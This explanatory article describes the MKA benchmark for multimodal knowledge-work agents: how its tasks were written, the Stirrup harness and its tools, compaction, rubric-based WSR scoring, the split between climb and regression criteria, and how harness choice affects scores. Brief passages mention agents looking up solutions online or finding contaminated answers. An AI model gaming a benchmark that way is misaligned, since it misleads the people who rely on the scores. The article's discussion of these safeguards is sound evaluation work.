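# The Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark from Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis

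## What is the MKA benchmark, and who made it?

The Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark tests AI agents, which are AI models that complete whole pieces of work on their own in many steps. Each task starts with a folder of files that a professional would have to look at as well as read, such as blueprints, circuit diagrams, X-rays and maps. The agent must use them to produce something a client or manager could use, usually a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. "Multimodal" refers to the mix of text and images, and "knowledge" is short for knowledge work, the common term for skilled desk jobs.

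The AI laboratory Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched MKA on 10 November 2026 with a technical paper and a public leaderboard. The test has 200 tasks, 20 from each of ten fields of work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 57% on the headline score, which counts only the harder items on the marking lists.

### Who did what

Google DeepMind designed the benchmark. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a paper with 31 authors, describes how professionals from 83 occupations wrote the tasks and the marking lists. Each professional had at least five years of experience, and a second expert with the same job profile checked every task. Google DeepMind also built the grader, an AI agent that marks the finished work against the lists.

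Artificial Analysis runs the test and supplies the harness, the software that gives each model its task and tools and applies the same limits to all of them. It runs the models on the 200 tasks, applies the grader and publishes the ranking. In its launch article, *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), the company thanks DeepMind for building the test and helping to bring it "exclusively" to Artificial Analysis.

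DeepMind's grader runs inside Artificial Analysis' harness and uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to do the marking. DeepMind's paper gives results for four models, while Artificial Analysis' launch article names a dozen. For the three leading models, the headline scores in the two publications agree to the nearest percentage point, but the costs per task differ, so anyone quoting a cost needs to say which publication it came from.

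News of the launch tended to simplify this arrangement. The summary at the top of Google's own announcement, *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (Doshi and Caine, 2026), credits only Google. So does the headline of a trade-press report, *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* (Rijo, 2026), although the article itself describes MKA as developed with Artificial Analysis. "Google's benchmark" is right about the authorship but leaves out who produces the ranking. "Developed with Artificial Analysis" could mislead readers into thinking that the company helped write the tasks. DeepMind thanks Artificial Analysis only for work on the harness evaluations and for hosting the leaderboard.

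It is common for one organization to write a benchmark and another to run it. Four days before the MKA launch, Artificial Analysis published *VIALS-AA* (2026), its own run of a test of scientific images written by another firm, Handshake AI. It used the same harness as for MKA and ran each of the 161 tasks three times. MKA differs in that Google DeepMind, which wrote it, also has models in the ranking, with Gemini 4 Carbon in second place.

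### What Artificial Analysis is

Artificial Analysis describes itself as "the independent benchmarking company for AI". It is based in San Francisco and says it has measured more than 500 models. According to *Artificial Analysis*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer, Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron began the project in 2023, after Hill-Smith had trouble choosing a model for a legal assistant, and opened it to the public in 2024. The company compares models on quality, speed and price, and sells advice and custom tests to technology providers and organisations that adopt AI.

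Its best-known publication is the Intelligence Index, which combines a model's results on nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single number. MKA is not one of the nine tests. A typical Artificial Analysis report, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (18 November 2026), gives a new Google model an index score of 61, with an average cost of $6.44 and an average time of about 21 minutes per task.

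### The basic terms, by way of a flooring quote

Suppose a flooring company is hiring someone to prepare quotes. It gives every applicant the same folder, with a scanned floor plan of a flat, photographs of the rooms and a supplier's price list. Each applicant must return a spreadsheet showing what new floors would cost.

A **benchmark** is this kind of trial for AI, in which every model does the same fixed set of tasks under the same conditions and is marked the same way. The flooring company's benchmark has one task.

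An **agent** does what the applicant does. The applicant works out the steps without being told, such as measuring the kitchen and then looking up the price of tiles. They carry out those steps, notice mistakes and decide when the quote is ready. An AI agent follows a similar loop. The model chooses an action, such as running code to open the price list, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it hands in its work. A chatbot that answers one question about the floor plan and stops is not working as an agent.

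The **harness** is the software that gives an AI agent a place to work and tools to use. A language model by itself only produces output such as text. When that output is a request to run code or look at a picture, the harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model. It also ends the session when the agent finishes or reaches a limit.

Models are hard to compare when they run in different harnesses. NVIDIA's *Six Agent Harness Capabilities for Higher Model Performance* reports double-digit swings in benchmark results from harness design alone, with the same model. NVIDIA was presenting its own harness, so it has some interest in reporting a large effect. To address the problem, DeepMind used Stirrup, a harness from Artificial Analysis, and gave every model the same instructions, tools and limits. Artificial Analysis' *Stirrup* (2025) introduced it as a light framework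 that lets the model decide how to organise its work.

Now suppose that the flooring company pays by the word, for the words an applicant reads as well as for those the applicant writes. AI companies charge for their models in much this way. The unit is the **token**, a small piece of text, often shorter than a word, or a small part of an image. Artificial Analysis lists the prices of Gemini 4 Neon as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million tokens written. An agent that read 2 million tokens and wrote 50,000 while preparing the flooring quote would therefore cost $6 plus $0.75, or $6.75, before any discount. Two million sounds like a lot for one floor plan and a price list. But the model usually has to take in the record of its earlier steps again at every new step, so the reading piles up. (Providers charge less for repeated material, which is where the discount comes in.)

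To mark the spreadsheets fairly, the flooring company lists what it wants before opening any of them: a total floor area between 61 and 63 square metres, tiles in the bathroom, and the customer's name at the top. The area is worth 5 points and the name 1, because a wrong area would ruin the quote and a missing name would not. A list like this is a **rubric**. Experts wrote one for every MKA task, with an average of about 71 pass-or-fail items, each weighted from 1 to 5.

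Finally, the company should not use the same flat every year. Once last year's quote is circulating, an applicant could copy it without measuring anything. AI models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and that text can include published tests and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives contamination as one possible reason why leading models came close to full marks on several older tests. GPT-5.2, for example, scored about 97% on the 2025 edition of a mathematics competition. A **private test set** guards against contamination because its makers do not publish the questions or the answers.

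In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave unpublished tests more weight in its own index "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By late October, tests with private questions or held-back answers made up 60% of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### The gap that DeepMind wanted to fill

The flooring quote also shows what DeepMind thought was missing from earlier tests. An agent can run a program that extracts the text from the scanned floor plan, but the output is just a string of words and numbers, such as "kitchen, 3.40, bedroom, 2.85". Without the walls, the agent can't tell from this text which length belongs to which room, which a person would see by looking at the drawing.

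Singh and colleagues argue that today's agents tend to convert files to plain text or simple tables, or to rely on software that recognises printed letters in a picture, even though the models inside them can interpret images well. The researchers call this a "text-and-code bias" and attribute it to training that centres on programming, a plausible explanation that they did not test experimentally. The bias matters because some files contain little text to extract. In one sample task, the agent has to recognise the city of Nottingham from a map without labels.

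DeepMind believes earlier tests of office work did not penalize the habit. Its main example is GDPval, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark in which models produce finished work from 44 occupations. The folders in GDPval include PDFs and slide decks, but a program can extract most of what the agent needs from them. When DeepMind took away Gemini 4 Carbon's tool for viewing images, the model's GDPval score did not change, but its MKA score fell.

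Other tests do require vision but involve less work. GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, gives the model long PDFs with each question, and the model answers in a single written reply. It has to find the relevant passage, but it does not work through the documents step by step with tools, combine different types of file or create a file of its own. In OSWorld, agents operate desktop programs, and DeepMind says they fail mostly because they click in the wrong place. The table shows part of Singh and colleagues' comparison.

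| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Needs sight | Many steps with tools | Several kinds of file | Open-ended finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Produce work from 44 occupations | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| APEX-Agents | Do projects in banking, consulting and law | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about professional PDFs | Yes | No | No | No |
| GDP.xlsx | Answer questions about one spreadsheet file | No | Yes | No | No |
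| OSWorld | Operate desktop programs | Yes, the screen | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| MKA | Turn a folder of visual files into finished work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a file in 88% of tasks |

MKA gets a yes in every column, but its designers chose the columns, so the table is more useful for showing which properties they wanted to combine. Each property already existed in some earlier test. DeepMind wanted all of them in one benchmark so that an agent would have to decide for itself when to write code and when to look.

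Google's announcement, as Rijo quotes it, has the stronger version of the claim about earlier tests: "Most knowledge work benchmarks can be solved with text alone." In DeepMind's paper, the researchers measured this directly for only one earlier benchmark, GDPval, with one model. For the others they argue from the design of the tests, which is reasonable for a benchmark made up entirely of spreadsheets but less decisive for APEX-Agents, where their table has "partly". The measurement supports the claim about GDPval, but they didn't test enough benchmarks to support "most".

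### What is public and what is private

Anyone can see or download the following:

- **The paper**, which describes how the experts made the tasks and how the scoring works. Its appendix prints the instructions for the AI grader in full.
- **The leaderboard**, on the website of Artificial Analysis.
- **The code of Stirrup**, in a public repository on GitHub.
- **MKA-Showcase**, a set of ten sample tasks, one from each field of work, complete with the instructions to the agent, the input files and the rubrics.

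The 200 scored tasks are private, along with their input files and rubrics. The ten published samples, called MKA-Showcase, show developers what sort of work the test involves, and none of them are among the scored tasks.

A researcher could run a new model in Stirrup on the ten public sample tasks, set up a grader with the published instructions and check each mark. The average would be an unreliable substitute for an MKA score, because each sample task would make up 10% of it, while each of the 200 private tasks makes up 0.5% of the real score. The researcher also cannot look up a private task to see whether its rubric was fair or whether a model deserved a mark that it lost. For the private tasks, the public has to rely on DeepMind's account of how it made them and Artificial Analysis' account of how it ran them.

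## What does a task contain, and how does an agent work through it?

Each MKA task consists of one written prompt and a folder of files. The prompt explains who needs the work and why, lists the requirements, and names the **deliverable**, the finished file or answer the agent has to hand in. The agent never sees the rubric or the task author's solution.

### How the experts made the tasks

An expert spent 3 to 8 hours writing each task, according to Singh and colleagues. The expert collected a realistic set of files, did the job to produce a model solution, and wrote the rubric, with a note on almost every item explaining where the right answer comes from. A second expert then checked the task for realism and accuracy.

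For all 200 tasks, that comes to between 600 and 1,600 hours of authors' time. The time spent on each task also limits its size. If collecting the files, solving the task and writing the rubric all fit into a working day, solving it can take an expert only a few hours. Artificial Analysis tests longer work separately with AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files.

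The task authors also worked quickly. An average rubric has about 71 items, so even an author who spent the full 8 hours on the rubric alone would have had less than seven minutes per item. Some mistakes seem likely at that pace, which makes the second expert's check important. Singh and colleagues do not report how many tasks the reviewers corrected or rejected.

DeepMind calls the ten fields of work sectors. The table gives some of the jobs in each.

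| Sector | Some of the jobs |
|---|---|
| Business | Management consultant, marketing analyst, procurement specialist |
| Construction | Architect, quantity surveyor, property appraiser |
| Education | School or university teacher, school psychologist, training specialist |
| Engineering | Mechanical engineer, chemical process engineer, power systems engineer |
| Finance | Financial analyst, auditor, marine insurance underwriter |
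| Healthcare | Radiologist, stroke neurologist, medical coding specialist |
| Law and government | Immigration attorney, patent attorney, procurement officer |
| Logistics and mapping | Land surveyor, transport planner, precision agriculture analyst |
| Science | Medicinal chemist, wildlife biologist, materials scientist |
| Software and data | Front-end engineer, data analyst, radio engineer |

Each sector has 20 of the 200 tasks, so it counts for a tenth of the score, however many people work in it. The tasks cover 83 occupations, an average of 2.4 tasks each, so MKA provides some evidence of how agents perform in healthcare as a whole but very little of how they perform on radiologists' work.

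### What goes in and what comes out

The 200 folders contain 1,459 files. Each folder has between 2 and 45 files, with an average of 7.3 and a median of 6. The table compares the files agents receive with the deliverables they must produce.

| Format | Input files | Tasks that ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| PDF | 628 (43.0%) | 45 (22.5%) |
| Images and scans | 334 (22.9%) | 9 (4.5%) |
| Spreadsheets | 159 (10.9%) | 32 (16.0%) |
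| Word documents | 149 (10.2%) | 42 (21.0%) |
| Plain text and map data | 88 (6.0%) | 30 (15.0%), all plain text |
| Slide decks | 51 (3.5%) | 34 (17.0%) |
| Simple data tables (CSV and TSV) | 50 (3.4%) | None |
| Interactive web pages | 2, included under plain text | 8 (4.0%) |

In 176 of the tasks (88%), the agent has to create or modify a file. In the other 24, it writes its answer in its closing message, and these appear under plain text in the table.

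Images make up almost a quarter of the inputs but are the deliverable in fewer than 5% of tasks. Slide decks are more common as deliverables than as inputs. A typical task therefore involves extracting information from drawings, scans and photographs and putting it into an ordinary office document.

The 43% for PDFs is harder to interpret because a PDF can contain almost anything. Some of the PDFs in MKA are floor plans and piping diagrams, which an agent has to look at. Others are company filings, leases and regulatory manuals, whose text a program can often extract accurately. The file counts show that the folders are varied, but not how often an agent needs vision.

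### A staffing review, from folder to workbook

The public sample task for the business sector gives the agent the job of a workforce planning analyst. A company wants a yearly staffing review of its 15 departments. The folder contains six files:

- a chart of voluntary leave by quarter, as a picture
- a matching chart of involuntary leave
- a table of how many people each department had to begin with
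- a PDF with the staffing rules, including how to break ties
- an Excel template in the company's branding
- the company's logo

The agent has to trace the flows between departments in both charts, then produce a branded two-sheet workbook that ranks each department's least and most frequent "feeders" (presumably the departments its people came from).

Both are alluvial charts, in which bands connect one column of blocks to the next and the width of each band shows the size of the flow. With 15 departments, there are 210 possible routes from one department to another (15 × 14), and many of the bands would cross. A text-recognition program could extract the department names and any numbers printed beside them, but it could not identify which band runs from, say, Finance to Legal.

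A sensible agent would probably begin with the files that code can open. It would read the rules early because they determine what to count. It would then view each whole chart, crop and enlarge the crowded parts to read them, and write down each flow as it went.

Next, the agent would have to combine the two charts. Suppose Legal received 3 people from Finance and 2 from Sales in the voluntary chart, and 1 from Finance and 2 from Sales in the involuntary chart. Both totals are 4, so the agent needs the tie-break rule from the PDF. If it misread one of the Sales bands as a 3, Sales would lead 5 to 4 and the agent would not apply the rule. The workbook would then have the wrong department at the top, and nothing in it would reveal the error.

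The agent would then fill in the company's template and add the logo. It could then convert the finished sheets to images to check for problems such as the logo covering figures. The rubric for this task has 90 items, well above the average.

### A solar survey and a slide deck

In the logistics and mapping sample, a city council wants to know which of its buildings would suit rooftop solar panels. The agent receives nine files and has to identify the city as Nottingham from an unlabelled map. It combines map layers of administrative boundaries, building outlines and heritage sites with a grid of sunlight measurements and a grid of heights from a laser survey. It also needs the council's property register and a text file of screening rules. The agent has to produce a Word report with maps and a ranked table of the five best council buildings. The rubric for this task has 62 items.

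An agent can do much of this in code once it has identified the city. It could probably work out the city from the coordinates stored in the map layers, without recognising anything in the picture.

In the engineering sample, the agent must make a six-slide presentation for a university mechanics lab, based on eight files. The presentation is about a mechanism with backlash, a small gap between parts such as gear teeth. While one part crosses the gap, the other does not push on it. When the part touches either side, a contact force appears and the equations of motion change. The agent reads the gap size and other values from a drawing and follows a flowchart for switching between the equations.

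It then has to find a motion that repeats. If *x*(*t*) describes the position and speed of the parts at time *t*, and the motion repeats after a time *T*, the agent needs a solution with *x*(*T*) = *x*(0). A reference paper in the folder explains a method called multiple shooting, which works like this:

1. Divide the time *T* into *N* shorter intervals and guess the state at the start of each one: *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, with *n* = *N*.
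2. Run the equations forward through each interval, which turns the starting state *s*ᵢ into an end state *F*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ).
3. Adjust the guesses until each interval ends where the next one starts, so that *F*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ) = *s*ᵢ₊₁, and the last interval ends at *s*₁.

The slides must include phase portraits, which plot speed against position. A repeating motion appears as a closed loop, so the agent can see whether its solution repeats. It can't use the loop to check that it read the gap correctly from the drawing, because a wrong gap could also produce a closed loop, but for a different mechanism. The deck must also follow a slide template and two documents of presentation instructions. Its rubric has 54 items.

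### A run in Stirrup

Stirrup, Artificial Analysis's harness, starts a fresh Linux environment for each task, isolated from other runs. The environment has four virtual processors, up to 16 GB of memory and the task's input files. It also has common software for office work, including LibreOffice for opening documents and Tesseract for recognising printed text.

The model gets the prompt and a list of file paths as text, but not the files themselves. A path gives only a picture's name and folder, so the agent has to choose to open the picture to see what is in it. In Artificial Analysis' version of GDP.pdf, by contrast, models that accept images normally get the page images along with the question.

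DeepMind's paper lists four tools:

- `code_exec` runs commands and Python programs, with a limit of five minutes per command.
- `view_image` puts a picture in front of the model's own vision.
- `web_search` searches the web.
- `finish` hands in the work and ends the run.

`view_image` accepts only image files. To look at a PDF page or slide, the agent first uses code to convert it to an image, then opens it with `view_image`. It can inspect its own deliverable the same way.

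In one of DeepMind's examples, Gemini 4 Carbon had to check a road-inspection report, a PDF with site photographs, against a manual of road damage and the contractors' price lists. The deliverable was a spreadsheet of repair costs, which had to include damage that was visible in the photographs but missing from the written log.

The agent extracted the photographs from the PDF with code and used `view_image` 68 times, on whole photographs and on enlarged details. It found hollows in the road surface that were missing from the log and matched them to the manual's pictures of potholes. It averaged 43 turns on this task, where a **turn** is one message from the model together with any tool calls in it. It read an average of 4.87 million tokens, or about 113,000 per turn, most of them presumably the record of its own earlier steps.

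In a second example, which required less looking, the agent received a drawing of a metal part and the specifications of a workshop's machines, and had to report whether the workshop could make the part. It used `view_image` 23 times on selected areas of the drawing to read dimensions, tolerances and the spacing between features. It averaged about 22 turns.

Singh and colleagues designed the MKA tool to keep images at their original resolution, which matters for work like this. Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, which also runs in Stirrup, shrinks every image to at most one megapixel. If an agent converts an A1 building plan into an image at 150 dots per inch, the result is about 17 megapixels, and lettering 3 millimetres high is about 18 pixels tall. Shrinking the image to one megapixel would leave the letters about 4 pixels tall, too small to read reliably. An agent could still crop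 the plan before viewing it, but it would first have to know where to crop.

When the work is ready, the agent calls `finish` and lists the files to submit. Artificial Analysis explains in Stirrup's documentation that the harness saves these files. The tool checks that each file exists but does not assess its quality.

### How long an agent can keep going

A run ends when the agent calls `finish`, after 250 turns, or after 8 hours. If the model writes a message without calling a tool, the harness prompts it to continue, so an agent cannot end the run by announcing that it is done. During the last 20 turns, the harness warns the agent of how many remain. If time or turns run out, the grader marks whatever the agent has produced.

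These limits look generous. Of the four models in DeepMind's paper, the one that worked longest averaged about 129 turns and 83 minutes per task. Some runs may still have reached a limit, since these are averages.

The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once, is a tighter constraint. MKA allows up to 1 million tokens for models that support it, but a long run with many pictures can fill even that. When the record of the run reaches 70% of the window, Stirrup shortens the record, a step called **compaction**.

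Singh and colleagues give only the 70% threshold, but Artificial Analysis describes the procedure for its version of GDPval. The harness prompts the model to summarise the state of the task, the work completed, the current files and the remaining steps. It then deletes the earlier turns and continues with the original prompt and the summary.

If MKA uses the same procedure, an agent that studied a wiring diagram before compaction would afterwards have only its own written summary of the diagram. It could reopen the file, which would still be in the folder, but only if it realised that it needed to. Compaction also affects models with smaller context windows more, because they reach the threshold sooner. A model with a window of 200,000 tokens reaches it at 140,000, while a model with a window of 1 million reaches it at 700,000.

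### Internet access and the fifth tool

MKA agents can access the internet through both the search tool and the code they run. Someone doing these jobs in an office could also look things up. But Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may find some information online that it was supposed to read from a picture.

The private tasks and their solutions should not be online, but some of the source material could be, since documents such as company filings and regulatory manuals are often public. An agent that has trouble reading a scanned table might find the same table as text on a website. That would be fine in office work, but it would not show that the agent can read a scan.

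Artificial Analysis runs three of its other tests without internet access: its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, its test of scientific images, and AA-Briefcase. In another, the coding test FrontierCode, a scanner checks the record of each run, and an agent that looked up the solution scores zero. Singh and colleagues do not describe a scanner like this for MKA.

DeepMind's paper lists the four tools above, but Artificial Analysis' launch article also mentions "web fetch". In Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, web search returns only the title, address and description of the top five results, and web fetch retrieves the main text of a page.

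Artificial Analysis' methodology page had no entry for MKA in late November 2026, so it does not settle the question. In the JavaScript version of Stirrup, a single component supplies both tools, according to Artificial Analysis' documentation, so the paper may have listed them under one name. Alternatively, DeepMind's runs and the leaderboard runs may have had slightly different tools. The difference probably matters little, since an agent with internet access can download a web page with a line of code.

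### One harness for every model

All models run in the same harness, Stirrup, so that their scores can be compared. Singh and colleagues chose a simple harness from an outside company so that no model would get a setup designed around it.

However, no harness suits every model equally well. When Artificial Analysis designed Stirrup, it studied leading agent systems and adopted some of their methods for handling memory and designing tools. It names Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an example. Stirrup could therefore suit Anthropic's models slightly better, although the MKA results do not show whether it does.

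A drawback of the shared harness is that MKA measures how a model performs in Stirrup, while most customers use a model through its maker's own product. Those products can include tools that a simple harness lacks. Harvey's original legal benchmark, for instance, gives agents ready-made scripts for producing Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Artificial Analysis leaves these scripts out of its version, so agents have to make the files with general software, and it warns that the two versions' scores are not directly comparable.

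A harness can have a very large effect on a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, where an AI model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI built for its own models.

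The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model does not have to reconstruct its understanding of a game from its notes.

The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so they are not a perfectly clean comparison. ARC Prize also published the scores for each setting:

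| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap is about 36 points at the maximum reasoning setting and about 80 at the low setting. The amount of reasoning made a big difference in the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter's 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the Standard harness's 62.7% run. ARC Prize also found that when the model solved a game in both harnesses at the same setting, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used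 49% fewer tokens.

Both sides of the argument about shared harnesses can cite these results. OpenAI had already argued against shared harnesses in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI described being puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI preserved its reasoning and turned on compaction. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra later supported its argument.

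The reporting of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% shows why models should be compared on a shared harness. Many reports set that score beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which made the newer model look more than twelve times as good. TNW, which had made the same comparison in its launch coverage, explains that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness and the 99.9% from the adapter. A fairer comparison is between GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and the 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

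ARC Prize decided to report both kinds of result and label them clearly. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. MKA only compares models under the same conditions.

The effect on MKA is probably smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, because Stirrup already uses compaction and an MKA agent can save notes and half-finished work as files. The agent also works from a folder that stays the same, while a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the rules and remember them. Singh and colleagues do not say whether Stirrup preserves a model's hidden reasoning between turns, the other feature OpenAI turned on.

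Even a small harness effect could change the ranking, though, because only about 3.6 points separate the top three models in DeepMind's paper. GPT-6 Astra's two headline results differ by 37 points. If the third-placed model gained a tenth of that from its maker's own harness, and the other two gained nothing, it would move into first place.

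## How is a piece of work turned into a score?

After an agent submits its deliverable, an AI grader marks each item on the task's rubric as passed or failed. DeepMind made several choices about how to calculate a score from these marks, and those choices affect what a figure such as Claude Fable 5.2's 57% means.

### What the rubrics contain

The 200 rubrics contain a total of 14,284 items, called **criteria**. The shortest rubric has 20 criteria and the longest has 150. Rubrics average about 74 criteria for tasks that require a file and about 52 for tasks that the agent answers in its closing message.

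The grader does not have access to the input files, so each criterion has to include the expected answer, with a tolerance where one applies. The table shows how often the experts used each weight from 1 to 5. Its last column is calculated from the other two, with all the criteria pooled.

| Weight | Share of criteria | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6% | 8% |
| 2 | 26.2% | 20% |
| 3 | 26.1% | 30% |
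| 4 | 21.4% | 33% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 9% |

The experts gave the top weight of 5 to only three or four criteria per task, which together carry about as many points as the least important criteria. An agent could fail all of the weight-5 criteria and still earn about 91% of the points. In practice it would probably lose more, because such serious mistakes tend to make other answers wrong too.

According to Rijo, Google's announcement gives factual accuracy 75% of the weight and visual design 25%. If so, an agent that gets all its facts right but lays out the report badly could lose up to a quarter of the points. Singh and colleagues instead label 94.5% of the rubric criteria as primary objectives and 5.5% as secondary ones. The secondary criteria are too few to make up a quarter of the total, so most of the design checks must count as primary.

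The experts noted where the right answer comes from for 99.6% of the criteria, and the 55 without a note all belong to one task. For 4,217 criteria, or 29.5%, the experts also listed other criteria as prerequisites. For example, a criterion about the total cost of a floor might depend on one about its area.

### The weighted satisfaction rate

To score a task, DeepMind adds up the weights of the criteria that the deliverable passed and divides by the total weight of the rubric. The result is the **weighted satisfaction rate**, or WSR. For task *i*:

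WSRᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the deliverable passed it and 0 if it failed.

Suppose an agent preparing the flooring quote misses an alcove that is visible only in one of the photographs, so the total area it calculates is too small. It recommends buying the flooring by the pallet, which happens to be the right advice for the true area too.

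| Criterion | Weight | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total area is between 61 and 63 square metres | 5 | Climb | Failed |
| Recommends pallets instead of single boxes | 4 | Climb | Passed |
| Includes the alcove | 3 | Climb | Failed |
| Has tiles in the bathroom | 2 | Regression | Passed |
| Has the customer's name at the top | 1 | Regression | Passed |

The agent passed three of the five criteria, but its score is below 60% because the criteria have different weights. It earned 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 of 15 points, for an **Overall WSR** of 47%. It earned 4 of 12 points on the three climb criteria, for a **Climb-WSR** of 33%, and all 3 points on the two regression criteria, for a **Regression-WSR** of 100%.

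A model's published score is the plain average of its task scores, so a task with 20 criteria counts as much as a task with 150. A criterion in the shortest rubric can therefore count more than seven times as much as one of the same weight in the longest. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one measure in the company's legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, instead pools the criteria from all tasks, which gives tasks with longer rubrics more influence. Averaging by task seems better for MKA, because a rubric's length depends partly on how finely its author divided the work.

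### How DeepMind separated the hard criteria from the easy ones

Many criteria cover basics that current models nearly always get right, such as using the requested format. If these counted towards the headline score, they would raise every model's result and narrow the differences between models. DeepMind therefore used four slightly older models as a reference panel:

- Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google
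- Gemini 3.6 Flash, also from Google
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic
- GPT-6.1 Sol, from OpenAI

Four models each attempted the tasks three times. Singh and colleagues labelled a criterion **regression** if all four models passed it in at least two of their three runs. In software development, a regression is a fault in something that used to work, and these 6,396 criteria check that newer models have not lost abilities that older ones had. The other 7,888 criteria, an average of about 39 per task, are **climb** criteria. The headline score, Climb-WSR, counts only the climb criteria.

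The split worked as DeepMind intended. All four newer models in the paper scored above 95% on the regression criteria, so those scores would have been little help in identifying the best model.

A criterion can be in the climb group without being hard. If three of the panel models passed it every time but the fourth failed it twice, it is still a climb criterion. Chance also affects the grouping. If each of the four models had an 80% chance of passing a criterion on any one run, and the runs were independent, the chance that all four would pass at least twice is about 64%, so more than a third of such criteria would end up in the climb group.

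Some easy climb criteria also come from 20 tasks that have no regression criteria. Singh and colleagues put every criterion of a task in the climb group if the panel consistently ran out of context on it, which presumably explains most or all of the 20. In these tasks, even a criterion as simple as the customer's name counts towards the headline score. The 20 tasks make up a tenth of that score, so a model that can finish long tasks gains some points from them that it would not get elsewhere.

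The grader's mistakes can also move criteria into the climb group. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the grader may have failed some correct work, and they required two passes in three runs, instead of three, partly to reduce the effect of one-off mistakes. But if the grader makes the same mistake every time, the criterion would still count as climb, and later models could lose the points even when their work is correct.

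### Why 57% does not mean 57% of the tasks

A Climb-WSR of 57% means that a model earned, on average, 57% of the points available for a task's climb criteria, not that it completed 57% of the tasks. An average task has about 39 climb criteria, so the model would have failed around 17 of them if its failures were spread evenly across the weights. The same score could come from moderately good work on every task or from a mixture of excellent and very poor work.

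The score also depends on the panel of models that decides which criteria count. The next table shows the scores for the same flooring quote, with the same mistakes, under different panels.

| Reference panel | Climb criteria | Climb-WSR |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | Area, pallets, alcove | 4/12 = 33% |
| Stronger: all four models also pass the pallet criterion | Area, alcove | 0/8 = 0% |
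| Weaker: every criterion defeats at least one model | All five | 7/15 = 47% |

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found large effects of this kind when they used 18 language models, one at a time, to remove easy questions from four existing tests. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before the filtering, but none scored above 45% after one of the strongest models had served as the filter. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter, and the remaining questions included a disproportionate number on which human annotators had disagreed.

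MKA's filter is much milder. It sets aside only the criteria that all four panel models reliably passed, and keeps more than half of the total. The filter also doesn't change the ranking in DeepMind's paper, since the four models finish in the same order on Overall WSR, which uses every criterion. The panel mainly affects the size of the headline numbers. DeepMind has frozen the split, so scores from different months remain comparable in this respect, but comparing 57% on MKA with 57% on another benchmark makes little sense.

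Filters like this are common, partly because models improve quickly. Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of the 70 problems from CritPt v2, a science test in its Intelligence Index, because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts.

### Panel models on the leaderboard

None of the four models that Singh and colleagues evaluated was on the reference panel. But on its public leaderboard, Artificial Analysis also ranks two models that were, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so it scores them on criteria that DeepMind selected partly by looking at their failures.

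Being on the panel probably lowers a model's headline score. When the other three panel models reliably passed a criterion, its classification depended on Sonnet 5.5. If Sonnet 5.5 also passed, the criterion became a regression criterion, and Sonnet 5.5 gets no credit for it in the headline score. If Sonnet 5.5 failed, the criterion became a climb criterion and can count against the model. A model outside the panel can fail just as many criteria, but some of them will be regression criteria, which don't affect its headline score.

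For example, suppose a rubric has 100 equally weighted criteria, and three of the four panel models reliably pass 60 of them. The fourth panel model and an outside model each fail 10 of those 60 and 20 of the remaining 40. The fourth panel model's 10 failures among the 60 become climb criteria along with the remaining 40, for a total of 50. It passes 20 of the 50 and scores 40%. If the outside model shares only three of those 10 failures, it passes 27 of the 50 and scores 54%. Both models have an Overall WSR of 70%.

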